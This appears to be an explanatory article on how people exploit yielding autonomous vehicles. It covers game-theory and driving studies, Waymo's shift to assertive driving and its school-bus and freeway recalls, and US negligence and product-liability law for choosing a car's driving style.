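Participants didn't seem to be trying to beat the AI just for the sake of winning. In a game called Stag Hunt, where betraying a cooperative partner would also have cost the participant money, 80% cooperated with the AI and 86% with a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

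In another experiment, participants played a game in which their partner took a risk with nothing extra to gain, so its cooperation looked like pure kindness. When the partner was human, 43% of participants repaid the kindness, compared with 22% when it was an AI. Those who didn't repay it felt less guilty if their partner was an AI.

The results were weaker in Chicken, the game most like a merge, where 69% of participants yielded to a human and 56% to the AI. When Karpus and colleagues repeated the game with different descriptions of the AI, more people yielded to the AI. They attribute this partly to participants exploiting it less and partly to participants being more cautious and cooperative in general, possibly because of the pandemic. They did replicate the result from the Trust game.

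*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) compared how 600 people in Japan and 604 earlier participants in the United States played two of the games.

| Game and country | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust (second player), United States | 75% | 34% |
| Trust (second player), Japan | 66% | 56% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma, United States | 49% | 36% |
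| Prisoner's Dilemma, Japan | 41% | 42% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time, and each earns more by betraying a partner who cooperates. People's treatment of the AI differed clearly between countries in the Trust game, but the difference was not statistically significant in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

When the researchers combined the study's two games, 61% of the Japanese participants they counted cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting a real difference of that size, so it doesn't show that people in Japan never exploit machines.

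Guilt may explain some of the difference between countries. On a scale from 0 to 6, people who had exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average in Japan and 0.7 in the United States. Americans who had exploited a human averaged 1.5, while Japanese participants felt about equally guilty whether they had exploited a human or an AI. But only people who had exploited their partner gave these ratings, so the ratings can't show that guilt stopped anyone else.

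The AI's points in these two games didn't benefit any person, but a robotaxi often carries a passenger, who loses time when someone cuts in. Karpus and colleagues cite research in which people shared more with a computer when its winnings went to a human. Drivers may therefore treat an occupied robotaxi better than an empty one.

*Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), a review, concludes that AI does not consistently weaken or strengthen cooperation, and that its effect depends on the structure of the interaction.

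### Giving way when software prevents the crash

Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, changed that structure. They had 150 pairs of people drive small robot cars over the internet. Each pair drove toward each other on a single-lane road ten times. Drivers earned up to $1.50 per round for reaching the other end quickly, and nothing if they crashed and never arrived. A driver could leave the road to let the other pass, but this cut their speed by 75%.

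Some cars braked automatically before an obstacle, and some steered around it at the last moment. Half of the pairs in the main experiment could also send two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!" The table shows shares of all rounds.

| Assistance | One driver gave way (no messages) | Drivers took turns giving way (no messages) | Drivers took turns giving way (messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6% | 5.3% | 24.7% |
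| Automatic braking | 48.6% | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 4.7% | 0% | 0% |

Automatic braking gave drivers more time to settle who would go, but one of them still had to leave the road. With automatic steering, both cars swerved if neither driver did, so driving straight ahead no longer risked a head-on crash. Drivers stopped taking turns, but they earned more per round than those without assistance. In a smaller experiment, the researchers switched off the automatic steering after five rounds, and drivers didn't give way noticeably more in the remaining five.

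Both drivers in this study were human, so it doesn't directly test how people treat an AV. But an AV that always yields removes the same risk. People may be even more tempted to exploit it, because automatic steering slowed both drivers, whereas only the AV is delayed when it yields.

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the game with 240 people, half of them driving palm-sized real cars and half driving virtual ones. Without automatic steering or messages, 11.3% of rounds ended in a crash with real cars and 18.7% with virtual ones. Real cars increased turn-taking when drivers could send messages (24.7%, against 17.3% with virtual cars) but reduced it when they couldn't (4.7%, against 15.3%). With automatic steering, nobody took turns in either setting.

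People were more careful with a real toy car than with a virtual one, even though the money was the same and nobody could get hurt. They would presumably be much more careful if a mistake could injure them. In the Chicken game of Karpus and colleagues, a player who crashed was only 40 cents worse off than if they had yielded. So these games probably overstate how many drivers would pull out in front of an AV and trust it to stop.

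They may be a better guide to situations where the driver risks nothing, such as when refusing to let an AV merge. That choice resembles the second player's decision in the Trust game, where the partner cannot respond.

### How drivers behave around AVs

A driving simulator comes closer to a real encounter. *Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared an AV that always yielded, one that never did, and one that responded to the other driver as people do. Fifty New Yorkers wore virtual-reality headsets and met the AVs at an intersection with yield signs, where both cars arrived at about the same time. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) analysed their driving. The table combines three layouts, and each percentage is based on 71 to 75 trials.

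| AV's behaviour | Human went first when the AV had right of way | Human went first when the human had right of way |
|---|---|---|
| Always yields | 72% | 81% |
| Responds as human drivers do | 45% | 69% |
| Never yields | 4% | 5% |

Some of this is automatic, because when an AV stops, someone else has to go first. The comparison between columns is more informative, because it shows that right of way mattered less when the AV always yielded. It made a difference of only 9 percentage points with that AV, compared with 24 with the human-like one.

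Broaddus and colleagues also fitted response maps, which predict how a driver will accelerate or brake from the recent positions of both cars:

acceleration = w₁ × human's recent path + w₂ × AV's recent path + constant

Each path covers three seconds and ends half a second earlier, to allow for reaction time. The weights come from the recorded driving, so the method doesn't assume that drivers are rational. In one layout, where neither car clearly had right of way, the map showed drivers accelerating earlier in front of the always-yielding AV than in front of the others. This was true even in trials where the AV eventually went first, though the always-yielding AV had at most 13 such trials.

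Some drivers may adapt more than others. In *Behavioral adaptation in mixed traffic* (2026), 36 people drove in a simulator where between 0% and 75% of the other cars were defensive AVs. As the share of AVs rose, aggressive drivers drove more aggressively in left turns and lane changes, moderate drivers did so only in lane changes, and defensive drivers didn't change. Each group was small, so the exact pattern is uncertain.

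The idea that people take advantage of cars that yield fits what drivers say about themselves. In a survey of 12,000 drivers in 11 countries, more combative drivers tended to see AVs as easier to deal with than human drivers, according to The Irish Times' *Aggressive drivers see autonomous cars as easy prey*. One British participant told the researchers, "They're going to stop and you're just going to nip round," GeekWire reports. But most of the drivers surveyed had probably never met an AV on the road, and the survey recorded their attitudes, not how they drove.

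Recorded traffic provides the most direct evidence. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compares 706 cut-ins by human drivers in front of Waymo cars with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven ones. Gaps below 10 metres were more common in front of Waymo cars (68% against 52%), but gaps below 5 metres were less common (9% against 14%).

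Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may be exploiting the AV, or may simply have learned that it brakes reliably. Another possible, more innocent explanation is that drivers needed less room in front of the AV because they were pulling away from it faster. Drivers who cut in were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than the AV, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than a human-driven car. The gaps still differed when the researchers compared only cases where the car behind was travelling at 40 to 65 km/h, but that comparison doesn't remove the difference in relative speed.

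The recordings also include only gaps that drivers took, not those they turned down, so they can't show whether drivers would have refused the same gaps in front of a human driver. Waymo first released the dataset in 2021, so it can't show how people treat the company's current cars.

*Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* (2025) cites a field test that supports the same conclusion. Its 18 drivers accepted smaller gaps around AVs than around human-driven cars. Together, these studies make it likely that some drivers take advantage of AVs, but they don't show this happening as widely as Millard-Ball's model allows.

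### Making AVs harder to exploit

An AV could occasionally refuse to yield. If the penalty for a crash in the two-car game is 1,000 units, even a selfish driver should give way to an AV that refuses more than about 0.5% of the time.

But the threat has to be real, because regular drivers can notice if an AV always brakes at the last moment. Suppose the AV does hold its course in one contested encounter out of 200, and one driver in 100 pulls out anyway. Then one contested encounter in 20,000 ends in a crash, and a fleet with 400,000 contested encounters a week has 20 crashes a week.

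A safer form of firmness is for the AV to go promptly when it is its turn, while staying ready to brake. In the New York simulator study, the human-like AV went first in 55% of the trials where it had right of way, compared with 28% for the always-yielding AV. Going promptly leaves a smaller safety margin when the other driver misreads the situation. Firmness also has to depend on whose turn it is, because the AV that never yielded went first in 95% of the trials where the human had right of way.

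Whether people take advantage can also depend on who they are. For *Calibrating Autonomous Vehicles’ Prosociality in Interaction with Human Road Users*, Hauber, Preis and Engeln interviewed 28 people in San Francisco. Drivers reported cutting in on overly cautious AVs. All of the cyclists and 77% of the pedestrians wanted AVs to drive defensively, compared with 42% of the drivers. Hauber and colleagues recommend that AVs defer to pedestrians and cyclists and be firmer with other vehicles. This puts the added risk on people protected by a car, but it doesn't address pedestrians who step out because they know the AV will stop.

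Companies could also make AVs look like ordinary cars. *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic* describes a field experiment in which people following an AV drove differently only when they could see that it was an AV. The experiment studied following, so it is indirect evidence about cutting in. People might also recognize an ordinary-looking AV by how it drives if it always yields.

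Disguising AVs would also make them harder to understand. Many of the people Hauber and colleagues interviewed were already bothered that AVs communicated so little, and a disguised AV couldn't use an external display to show cyclists that it had detected them, because the display would reveal that the car was an AV. Karpus and colleagues also warn that people who can't tell humans from machines might start treating everyone worse.

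Fining drivers who cut in dangerously wouldn't require any change to how AVs drive. AVs already record the cars around them precisely enough for researchers to measure gaps, so companies could send video of dangerous cut-ins to the police. Even rare fines could outweigh the benefit of cutting in. A one in 1,000 chance of a $200 fine costs a driver 20 cents on average, while saving five seconds is worth about 3 cents to someone who values their time at $20 an hour.

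There seems to be no published test of whether this would work, and it could only deter drivers who knew about the fines. It also couldn't stop behaviour that is selfish but legal, such as refusing to let an AV merge. The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because every AV would become a police camera, run by a company that benefits when other drivers give way to its cars.

Millard-Ball mentions fences, fewer crosswalks and stricter jaywalking enforcement, which would keep AVs moving by making it harder to get around on foot. His alternative is to give more city-centre streets to pedestrians and have AVs drop passengers off at the edge, so passengers would have to walk farther.

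## What has happened on public roads as robotaxis became more assertive?

If people take advantage of cars that yield, a robotaxi company can make its cars yield less. In 2025 Waymo made its San Francisco cars more assertive, meaning they were designed to claim a contested gap more often instead of giving it up. The reason Waymo gave was that overly passive cars disrupt traffic, not that people were exploiting them.

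### When robotaxis gave way to almost everyone

For years, a Waymo car that reached a stop sign at the same time as another car would let the other driver go first, according to Bindley. It also readily let in drivers who were steering around a left-turning car. This helped other drivers more than it helped passengers. Jennifer Jeffries, who has spent nearly 3,000 minutes in Waymo cars since May 2024, used to avoid taking them downtown. One had sat for several minutes behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture.

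A car can also get in the way by taking an indirect route. In Tech Brew's *In San Francisco, robotaxis navigate more than just steep streets* (2023), a passenger describes a ride home on which the car made four left turns instead of one right turn. One of the left turns crossed a lane where traffic had slowed for a pedestrian. The car was still turning when that traffic started moving again, and other drivers honked.

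Waymo (2022) said in a post to San Franciscans that feedback from hundreds of riders was helping it tune the car, including how it braked at the city's many four-way stops. Drivers stuck behind a Waymo car can't rate its driving as riders can.

People associate cautious AVs most with rear-end collisions. Their 57% share of California AV crashes, mentioned earlier, could have arisen in very different ways. Suppose human-driven cars have 100 crashes over some distance, and in 30 of them another driver hits the car from behind. All the numbers in the table except the 57% are invented.

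| Car | Hit from behind | All other crashes | Share hit from behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-driven | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| AV that avoids most other crashes | 30 | 23 | 57% |
| AV that often brakes unexpectedly | 93 | 70 | 57% |

The AV that avoids most other crashes is much safer than a human driver, and other drivers rear-end it no more often than they rear-end human drivers. They rear-end the AV that brakes unexpectedly three times as often. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to compare an AV's rear-end crashes per mile with those of human drivers on the same kinds of road.

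### Waymo's change of style

By June 2025, Waymo's cars had apparently started to drive differently, according to SFist (2025), citing the San Francisco Chronicle. The Chronicle's reporter had ridden with William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco who was tracking the changes.

In December, Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told Bindley that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco because the city gets so busy, and that cars that are too passive become disruptive. Waymo's case for assertiveness is therefore partly about saving other people time, although Ludwick gave no figures for how much time anyone had lost.

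His example was a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers aren't supposed to cross a double yellow line or obstruct traffic, but a car stuck behind the truck can't obey both rules. A human driver would cross the line, and Waymo's cars now do the same.

Crossing the line helps the passengers and anyone queuing behind them, but oncoming drivers bear the extra risk. The size of that risk depends mostly on how far the car can see. If passing the truck takes 6 seconds and 30 metres, and oncoming traffic is travelling at 13 metres per second (47 km/h), the car needs at least 108 metres of clear road before it pulls out.

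Some of the other behaviour that Bindley describes is harder to defend:

- At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo car set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Seconds later it changed lanes without signalling.
- In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn and pulled it over, though they couldn't ticket a car with no driver.
- A San Francisco resident heard from a friend about a Waymo car that slowed for a stop but never quite reached zero. Waymo says it designs its cars to stop fully.

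Setting off alongside another car may not have delayed anyone, because that car was already using the intersection. Failing to signal was worse, since it took away a cue other drivers rely on and saved the passengers no time. Ludwick wouldn't discuss specific incidents, so it isn't clear which of them Waymo intended. It's also impossible to tell from these anecdotes how often the cars do such things or whether they did them less before.

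Jeffries now happily takes Waymo cars downtown, although they sometimes pass so close to other cars that she notices. She is only one customer, but her willingness to ride is what a company would hope for. The cars still get stuck. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter mentions a passenger who reported spending 50 minutes behind a cluster of other Waymo cars.

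### Setting off behind a pedestrian

Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk in front of a Waymo car, and it started to accelerate as soon as he was past its front. He told Bindley that this caught him off guard. SFist describes the same habit and notes that most human drivers do this too, even if it is technically against the rules.

The physical danger can be small. Suppose the car is 3 metres from a pedestrian's path and pulls away at 1 m/s² just as the pedestrian, walking at 1.4 m/s, clears its front corner. The car takes about 2.4 seconds to reach the path, and by then the pedestrian has walked another 3.4 metres. If they turned back after one second, the car would be doing only 1 m/s and could brake to a stop in about 13 centimetres. Waiting for them to cross two more lanes would delay the passengers by another 5 seconds.

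A planner that counts only collision risk would therefore go. But the pedestrian can't see that calculation and has to trust that the car has noticed them. Tolksdorf and colleagues raised the same problem with cut-ins. Most of the pedestrians Hauber and colleagues interviewed wanted AVs to drive defensively.

Two reports of a habit aren't enough to establish how well robotaxis yield. Researchers would need to count how often the cars stop for people waiting at crosswalks without signals, and measure the time between a pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car reaching that spot. They would also need the same numbers for human drivers at the same crosswalks.

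Bloomberg's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes a Waymo statement that its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, a reduction of about 92%. That is reassuring, but crash figures don't show how often someone had to hurry or step back.

In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h), braked, and stopped almost immediately after the collision. The child reported minor injuries. Nothing in that account suggests the car was trying to go first.

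### How courtesy sent cars past school buses

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, which is illegal because children may be crossing. Waymo gave the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, an explanation other than assertive driving, although the behavior looks assertive.

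According to Waymo's filing with NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company had designed its cars to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was blocking the bus and drive on to clear the path.

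So the car broke the law by making way for the school bus when it should have stayed stopped. Giving more weight to other people's progress would have made this problem worse. The fix, which is similar to the hard limits described earlier, prevents the software from prioritising getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

Waymo linked the fault to 12 citations and no collisions. It had updated all 3,067 affected cars by 17 November and filed a recall in December. Such a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, which the company can fix with a software update without taking the cars off the road.

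The faulty release reached most of the fleet in mid-September, the same month as the illegal U-turn in San Bruno. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the cars' driving style had already begun to change by June and the filing doesn't attribute the school-bus fault to more assertive settings.

The violations didn't end with the update. School Bus Fleet reports that the Austin school district in Texas had counted at least 19 by early December. Five of them came after a letter of 5 November in which Waymo said that software updates were in place. Some of those five may have involved cars that didn't have the update yet, since it took until 17 November to reach every car.

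That can't explain what happened on 12 January 2026, which the NTSB describes in its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. Its software prompted a remote assistance agent in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. Four other vehicles passed the bus before the agent wrongly replied "No". The Waymo car then drove on, and the vehicle behind followed it.

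The planner had been more cautious than most of the drivers around it. Setting the planner to yield more would have helped only if that had let the car disregard the agent's answer.

Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* reports another case in Austin on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the fix had worked. Most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*), but citations include only the violations that somebody recorded and pursued.

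### Closed lanes and police signals

As Waymo expanded, its cars kept encountering situations they weren't prepared for, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (August 2026). Flooded roads were one example. In its filing for a May recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo said that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a lane that could be too flooded to drive through.

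Freeway construction was a more persistent problem. The table draws on the filing for Waymo's June recall, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), and on Wilkins's *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (2026) for details of its November recall.

| Dates in 2026 | What Waymo cars did | What Waymo did next |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, in six incidents | Restricted freeway driving until it had improved how cars respond to closures |
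| 18 May | Drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area (seven cars) | Restricted freeway driving, updated the software and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Entered closed freeway lanes, in eight incidents | Updated the software on 6 November |
| 9 November | Entered lanes that cones marked as closed (three cars) | Stopped freeway driving nationwide and filed another recall |

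According to the June filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or wrongly prioritised avoiding another hazard on the freeway. Elliot Slade, a passenger in the Bay Area in May, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" as it neared a point where the lanes merged.

The June update was supposed to address both causes. It improved recognition of construction zones, ranked them above other hazards, and made cars slow down if they might be in one. The cars were entering closed lanes again by October.

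On 6 November, a Waymo car also tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280 near San Francisco. In a traffic break, police cars hold back all traffic so workers can clear something from the road ahead. Potter describes the car edging towards an opening beside the patrol cars and hesitating before officers drove into the gap to block it. Hogan points out that drivers who have never seen a traffic break usually work out that they should stay behind the police, even without a sign or marking.

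California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways starting on 11 November. It called the driverless freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering work zones, according to Rivers' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Three cars had driven into a closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The ban will last until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*.

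Waymo then suspended freeway driving everywhere else. It had been using freeways in five of its 13 operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). On 19 November it filed two recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

One Waymo recall concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the freeway incidents, and was still working on a permanent fix at the end of November. The other recall concerns intersections where police direct traffic by hand, because a car could fail to stay stopped after an officer's signal. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then briefly hid the officer from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating the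 software for this second recall on 6 November.

### Pushy or mistaken?

Most of the incidents that led to recalls don't look like a car knowingly putting its passengers first.

| Behaviour | What is known about the cause | Most likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing a double yellow line to pass a truck | Waymo says its cars do this deliberately | None if the road is clear; assertive by design |
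| Setting off behind a pedestrian | Matches the style Waymo says it wants | Probably assertive by design |
| Passing school buses in autumn 2025 | Software wrongly calculated that the car was in the way | Misplaced courtesy |
| Passing a school bus in January 2026 | Remote agent gave a wrong answer | Human error |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | Software missed the closure or ranked another hazard above it | Recognition or priorities |
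| Driving into a flooded lane | Car detected the water but might not stop | Response too weak |
| Moving after a police signal to stop | In one case, something hid the officer | Losing track of an instruction |
| Trying to pass a traffic break | No published explanation | Unclear |

But assertiveness affects how much harm a mistake can do. A passive car that misreads a closed lane will often stop and hold people up, while an assertive one is more likely to drive around the obstruction and end up among construction workers. The traffic break may be an example, if the software treated the patrol cars as slow or stationary traffic and looked for a way around them as it would with a parked truck.

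A hypothetical example shows why the same setting can suit a city street but not a freeway. Suppose a car gains 1 unit by driving around an ordinary obstruction and loses 200 by driving into a closed area. It should then go around only if the chance of a closure is below about 0.5%. Suppose also that its software detects 95% of closures and never mistakes an ordinary obstruction for one.

| Road | Blocked lanes that are really closures | Chance of a closure when the software detects none | Best choice |
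|---|---|---|---|
| City street | 1% | 0.05% | Go around |
| Freeway | 50% | 4.8% | Wait |

The software is equally accurate in both places, and the planner gives everyone the same weight, but blocked freeway lanes are much more likely to be closures. To justify going around on this freeway, the software would have to spot about 99.5% of closures. Designers could also make the car more hesitant on freeways, but stopping in fast traffic is also dangerous.

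### What the crash record can show

Waymo's cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, according to the company's analysis, reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, 2026). That is good evidence that Waymo's software, sensors and operating rules together have been safer than human driving where Waymo operates.

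The total doesn't show whether becoming more assertive helped. The table gives two invented histories in which the change came after the first 100 million miles, and both lead to the same total.

| Effect of the change | Injury crashes, first 100 million miles | Injury crashes, next 170 million miles | Whole period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash rate rises by about a third | 85% fewer than humans | 80% fewer | 82% fewer |
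| Crash rate falls by 44% | 75% fewer | 86% fewer | 82% fewer |

Waymo's reported reduction in the most serious crashes rose from 91% in Bindley's article to 95% in a September 2026 figure that Rivers mentions, but this difference doesn't show how assertiveness affected safety. Over the same period, the company expanded to more cities and changed many other parts of its software. Those changes could have hidden a harmful effect of assertiveness or produced an improvement unrelated to it.

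A crash total can also hide effects that cancel out. Assertive cars should be hit from behind less often if they brake unexpectedly less often, but they may have more collisions while merging or turning if they pull into more gaps in traffic. Counting each type of crash separately would help to distinguish these effects.

The injury-crash total also leaves out most of what worried regulators in 2026, such as cars passing school buses or entering construction zones without hitting anyone. It doesn't count other people's delays either, which were Waymo's main argument for becoming more assertive.

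The best comparison would be between cars running on the same streets at the same times, with the same software except for a randomly assigned setting that makes them more assertive or more yielding. Comparing people who choose their own style, as Tesla's driving profiles allow, would mix up the effect of the style with differences between the people.

Injury crashes are too rare for a quick comparison of the yielding and assertive settings. If cars on the yielding setting have 0.8 injury crashes per million miles, Waymo would need about 200 million miles in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a 50% increase on the assertive setting. For the same chance of detecting a 20% increase, it would need about 1.1 billion miles, four times its whole record through June 2026.

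Researchers could get answers sooner by measuring more common events, such as how often other drivers brake hard for the car, how closely it passes pedestrians, and how long people wait behind it. These are less direct measures of harm, but they would also show who gains time and who loses it. The results might not apply to other companies, including those running robotaxis in China, because their cars use different software and drive in different traffic.

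Waymo already has much of what such a test would require. It owns the cars and controls their software, and it installed the school-bus fix in stages over 12 days. If it chose at random which cars got an update first, it could use even an ordinary release to measure how a change in driving style affects people outside the cars.

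## Who is liable when a car is designed to push in or to give way?

If a company measures how different driving styles affect people outside its cars, lawyers for someone hurt by one of those cars can demand the measurements as evidence and ask why the company chose the style it did. In the United States, most such claims fall under state law. Most of the examples here come from California, where Waymo has faced many of the complaints about pushy driving.

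### Negligence and defective design

Negligence is carelessness that causes harm. An injured person has to show that someone owed them a duty of care, fell short of it, and caused the injury by doing so. The court compares the defendant with a reasonable person, whatever the defendant was actually thinking. CALI's *Negligence*, a chapter of a law textbook, advises looking for a precaution that the defendant could have taken but didn't. Skipping it may still be reasonable if it would have cost too much or ruled out something valuable. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put this into a formula, under which someone is negligent if

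burden of the precaution < probability of the harm × size of the loss

Product liability makes companies responsible for defective products. A manufacturing defect affects individual units, such as one car with a badly fitted brake, while a design defect affects every unit built as intended. Driving style is part of the design, because every car with the same software and settings drives the same way. According to Mobility Engineering's *When Autonomy Underperforms*, the claimant in a design case must prove that the manufacturer didn't properly weigh the alternatives and trade-offs.

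California makes this easier for claimants. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), they can win by showing either that the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect or that its design caused their injury. In the second case, the company can avoid liability by proving that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Bystanders can also sue, so a driver whom an AV cuts off can bring a claim against its maker.

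### One merge, three settings

Suppose a self-driving car's lane is about to end. On an assertive setting, the car moves into a short gap in the next lane, and the driver behind brakes too late and hits it. If a person had been driving the merging car, a jury would consider the gap, the speeds and what that person could see. Courts also make some allowance for people who have to react to a sudden emergency.

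Emmons (2020), in *Reasonable Robot Standard*, points out that a fully automated car's possible reactions come from programming, not from a driver's momentary judgement. The planner still picks each motion on the spot, but it uses a setting that the company chose months earlier for its whole fleet. The company had time to try other settings, so a court can ask how the car would have behaved under them.

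The table illustrates such a comparison for a million merges, using invented numbers. It assumes that each crash does $50,000 of harm and that delay costs each person $20 an hour.

| Setting | Crashes while merging | Rear-end crashes while waiting | Cost of crashes | Delay per merge, all road users | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assertive | 6 | 1 | $350,000 | 5 s | $28,000 |
| Moderate | 2 | 2 | $200,000 | 10 s | $56,000 |
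| Yielding | 1 | 7 | $400,000 | 30 s | $167,000 |

Switching from assertive to moderate would add $28,000 of delay and prevent $150,000 of harm. By Hand's formula, the company was negligent not to switch. The yielding setting causes more delay and more harm than the moderate one, so a company could be at fault for choosing either extreme.

The driver behind also has to show that the moderate setting would have prevented this particular crash. An expert can test this by feeding the AV's recordings back into its planner with a different setting, which isn't possible with a human driver's decision. If the planner now stays out of the gap, the moderate setting would clearly have prevented the crash. If it still enters the gap but more slowly, the expert has to predict how the driver behind would have responded, which is much less certain.

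A planner trained by imitation has no courtesy weight to change, so an expert might instead compare it with an earlier software release. If the company made its cars less assertive after the crash, a claimant in California can use that update as evidence of defective design, but not of negligence.

Jurors can also react badly to a company that weighs lives and injuries against money. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Company* (1981), a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. Ford had known that the Pinto's fuel system was dangerous and had decided against inexpensive fixes. A company that draws up a table like the one above and picks the moderate setting has followed Hand's formula, but it may still fear how the table would look in court. That gives it a reason not to write one, which would make it much harder to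 check how much weight its cars give other road users.

Little of this has been tested in real merging crashes. In 2016, a Google self-driving car in California hit the side of a bus while moving around some sandbags. The test driver had expected the bus to let the car in, according to Webb (2017). Google accepted some responsibility and changed its software so that its cars would rely less on buses giving way.

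The next year, a car from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, began changing lanes in San Francisco. Popular Science's *A motorcyclist is suing GM after crashing into its self-driving car* describes how the car abandoned the lane change when the gap shrank, moved back into its own lane and collided with a motorcycle. The rider, Oscar Nilsson, claimed that the car had veered into him. AutoTrader.ca (2018) reports that GM said he had been riding between two lanes and moved into the car's lane as it re-centred, and that police blamed him in their report for passing on the right.

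Nilsson sued GM for negligence, arguing that the company owed him a duty of care, according to his complaint as quoted by the law firm Lemberg Law. The two sides settled, so no court decided whether the car had driven carelessly. The crash also shows that abandoning a merge, the safe option in earlier examples, can endanger anyone who has moved into the space the car left.

### When breaking a traffic law proves fault

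An injured person has an easier case if the AV broke a traffic law. In California, the court presumes that a driver was negligent if breaking a safety law caused the injury, the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident, and the injured person is someone the law was meant to protect. Lawyers call this negligence per se. An unrelated violation, such as rolling through a stop sign a minute before the merge, wouldn't prove that the AV merged carelessly.

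The rule also doesn't help much with the size of the gap. California allows a lane change only when the driver can make it "with reasonable safety", so the driver behind still has to show that the merge was unreasonable to prove a violation. The rule helps more when the AV fails to signal, because the driver behind can point to a specific duty that it failed to perform.

A defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that they did what a sensible person who wanted to obey the law would have done. A company that programmed its cars to break the law would struggle to show this, unlike a driver whose brakes failed without warning.

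Courts sometimes excuse deliberate violations. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), New York's highest court considered two people who walked along the wrong side of a road because traffic was much heavier on the correct side. It held that breaking the rule wasn't automatically negligent when obeying it would have been more dangerous. Waymo could make the same argument for crossing a double yellow line if staying behind a stopped truck would put people at risk. The argument is weaker if staying there would only cause a delay.

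### Tesla's rolling stops and "Mad Max"

The clearest examples of law-breaking as a product feature come from Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system. The driver must supervise FSD at all times, so cars with it aren't AVs in the sense used here, but Tesla lets owners choose how assertively the cars drive.

In October 2020, Tesla released software that could roll through all-way stops at up to 5.6 mph (9 km/h). It did so only under seven conditions, which Tesla listed in its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022):

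- The owner had turned the function on.
- The car was approaching an all-way stop.
- It was travelling below 5.6 mph.
- It detected no relevant moving cars nearby.
- It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists nearby.
- It had a good enough view of the intersection.
- Every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

These conditions removed much of the danger. At 5.6 mph, a car that brakes at 4 m/s² stops in about 0.8 metres. But five of the seven conditions would not protect a cyclist the software had failed to detect, whereas a full stop gives both the car and the cyclist more time. The owner saved a second or two at each stop sign in exchange for that risk.

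NHTSA met Tesla about the "rolling stop" function on 10 and 19 January 2022. On 20 January, Tesla decided to recall all 53,822 affected cars and disable the function. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta "Rolling Stop" Functionality* describes the recall as proactive, but the timing suggests that NHTSA strongly influenced the decision.

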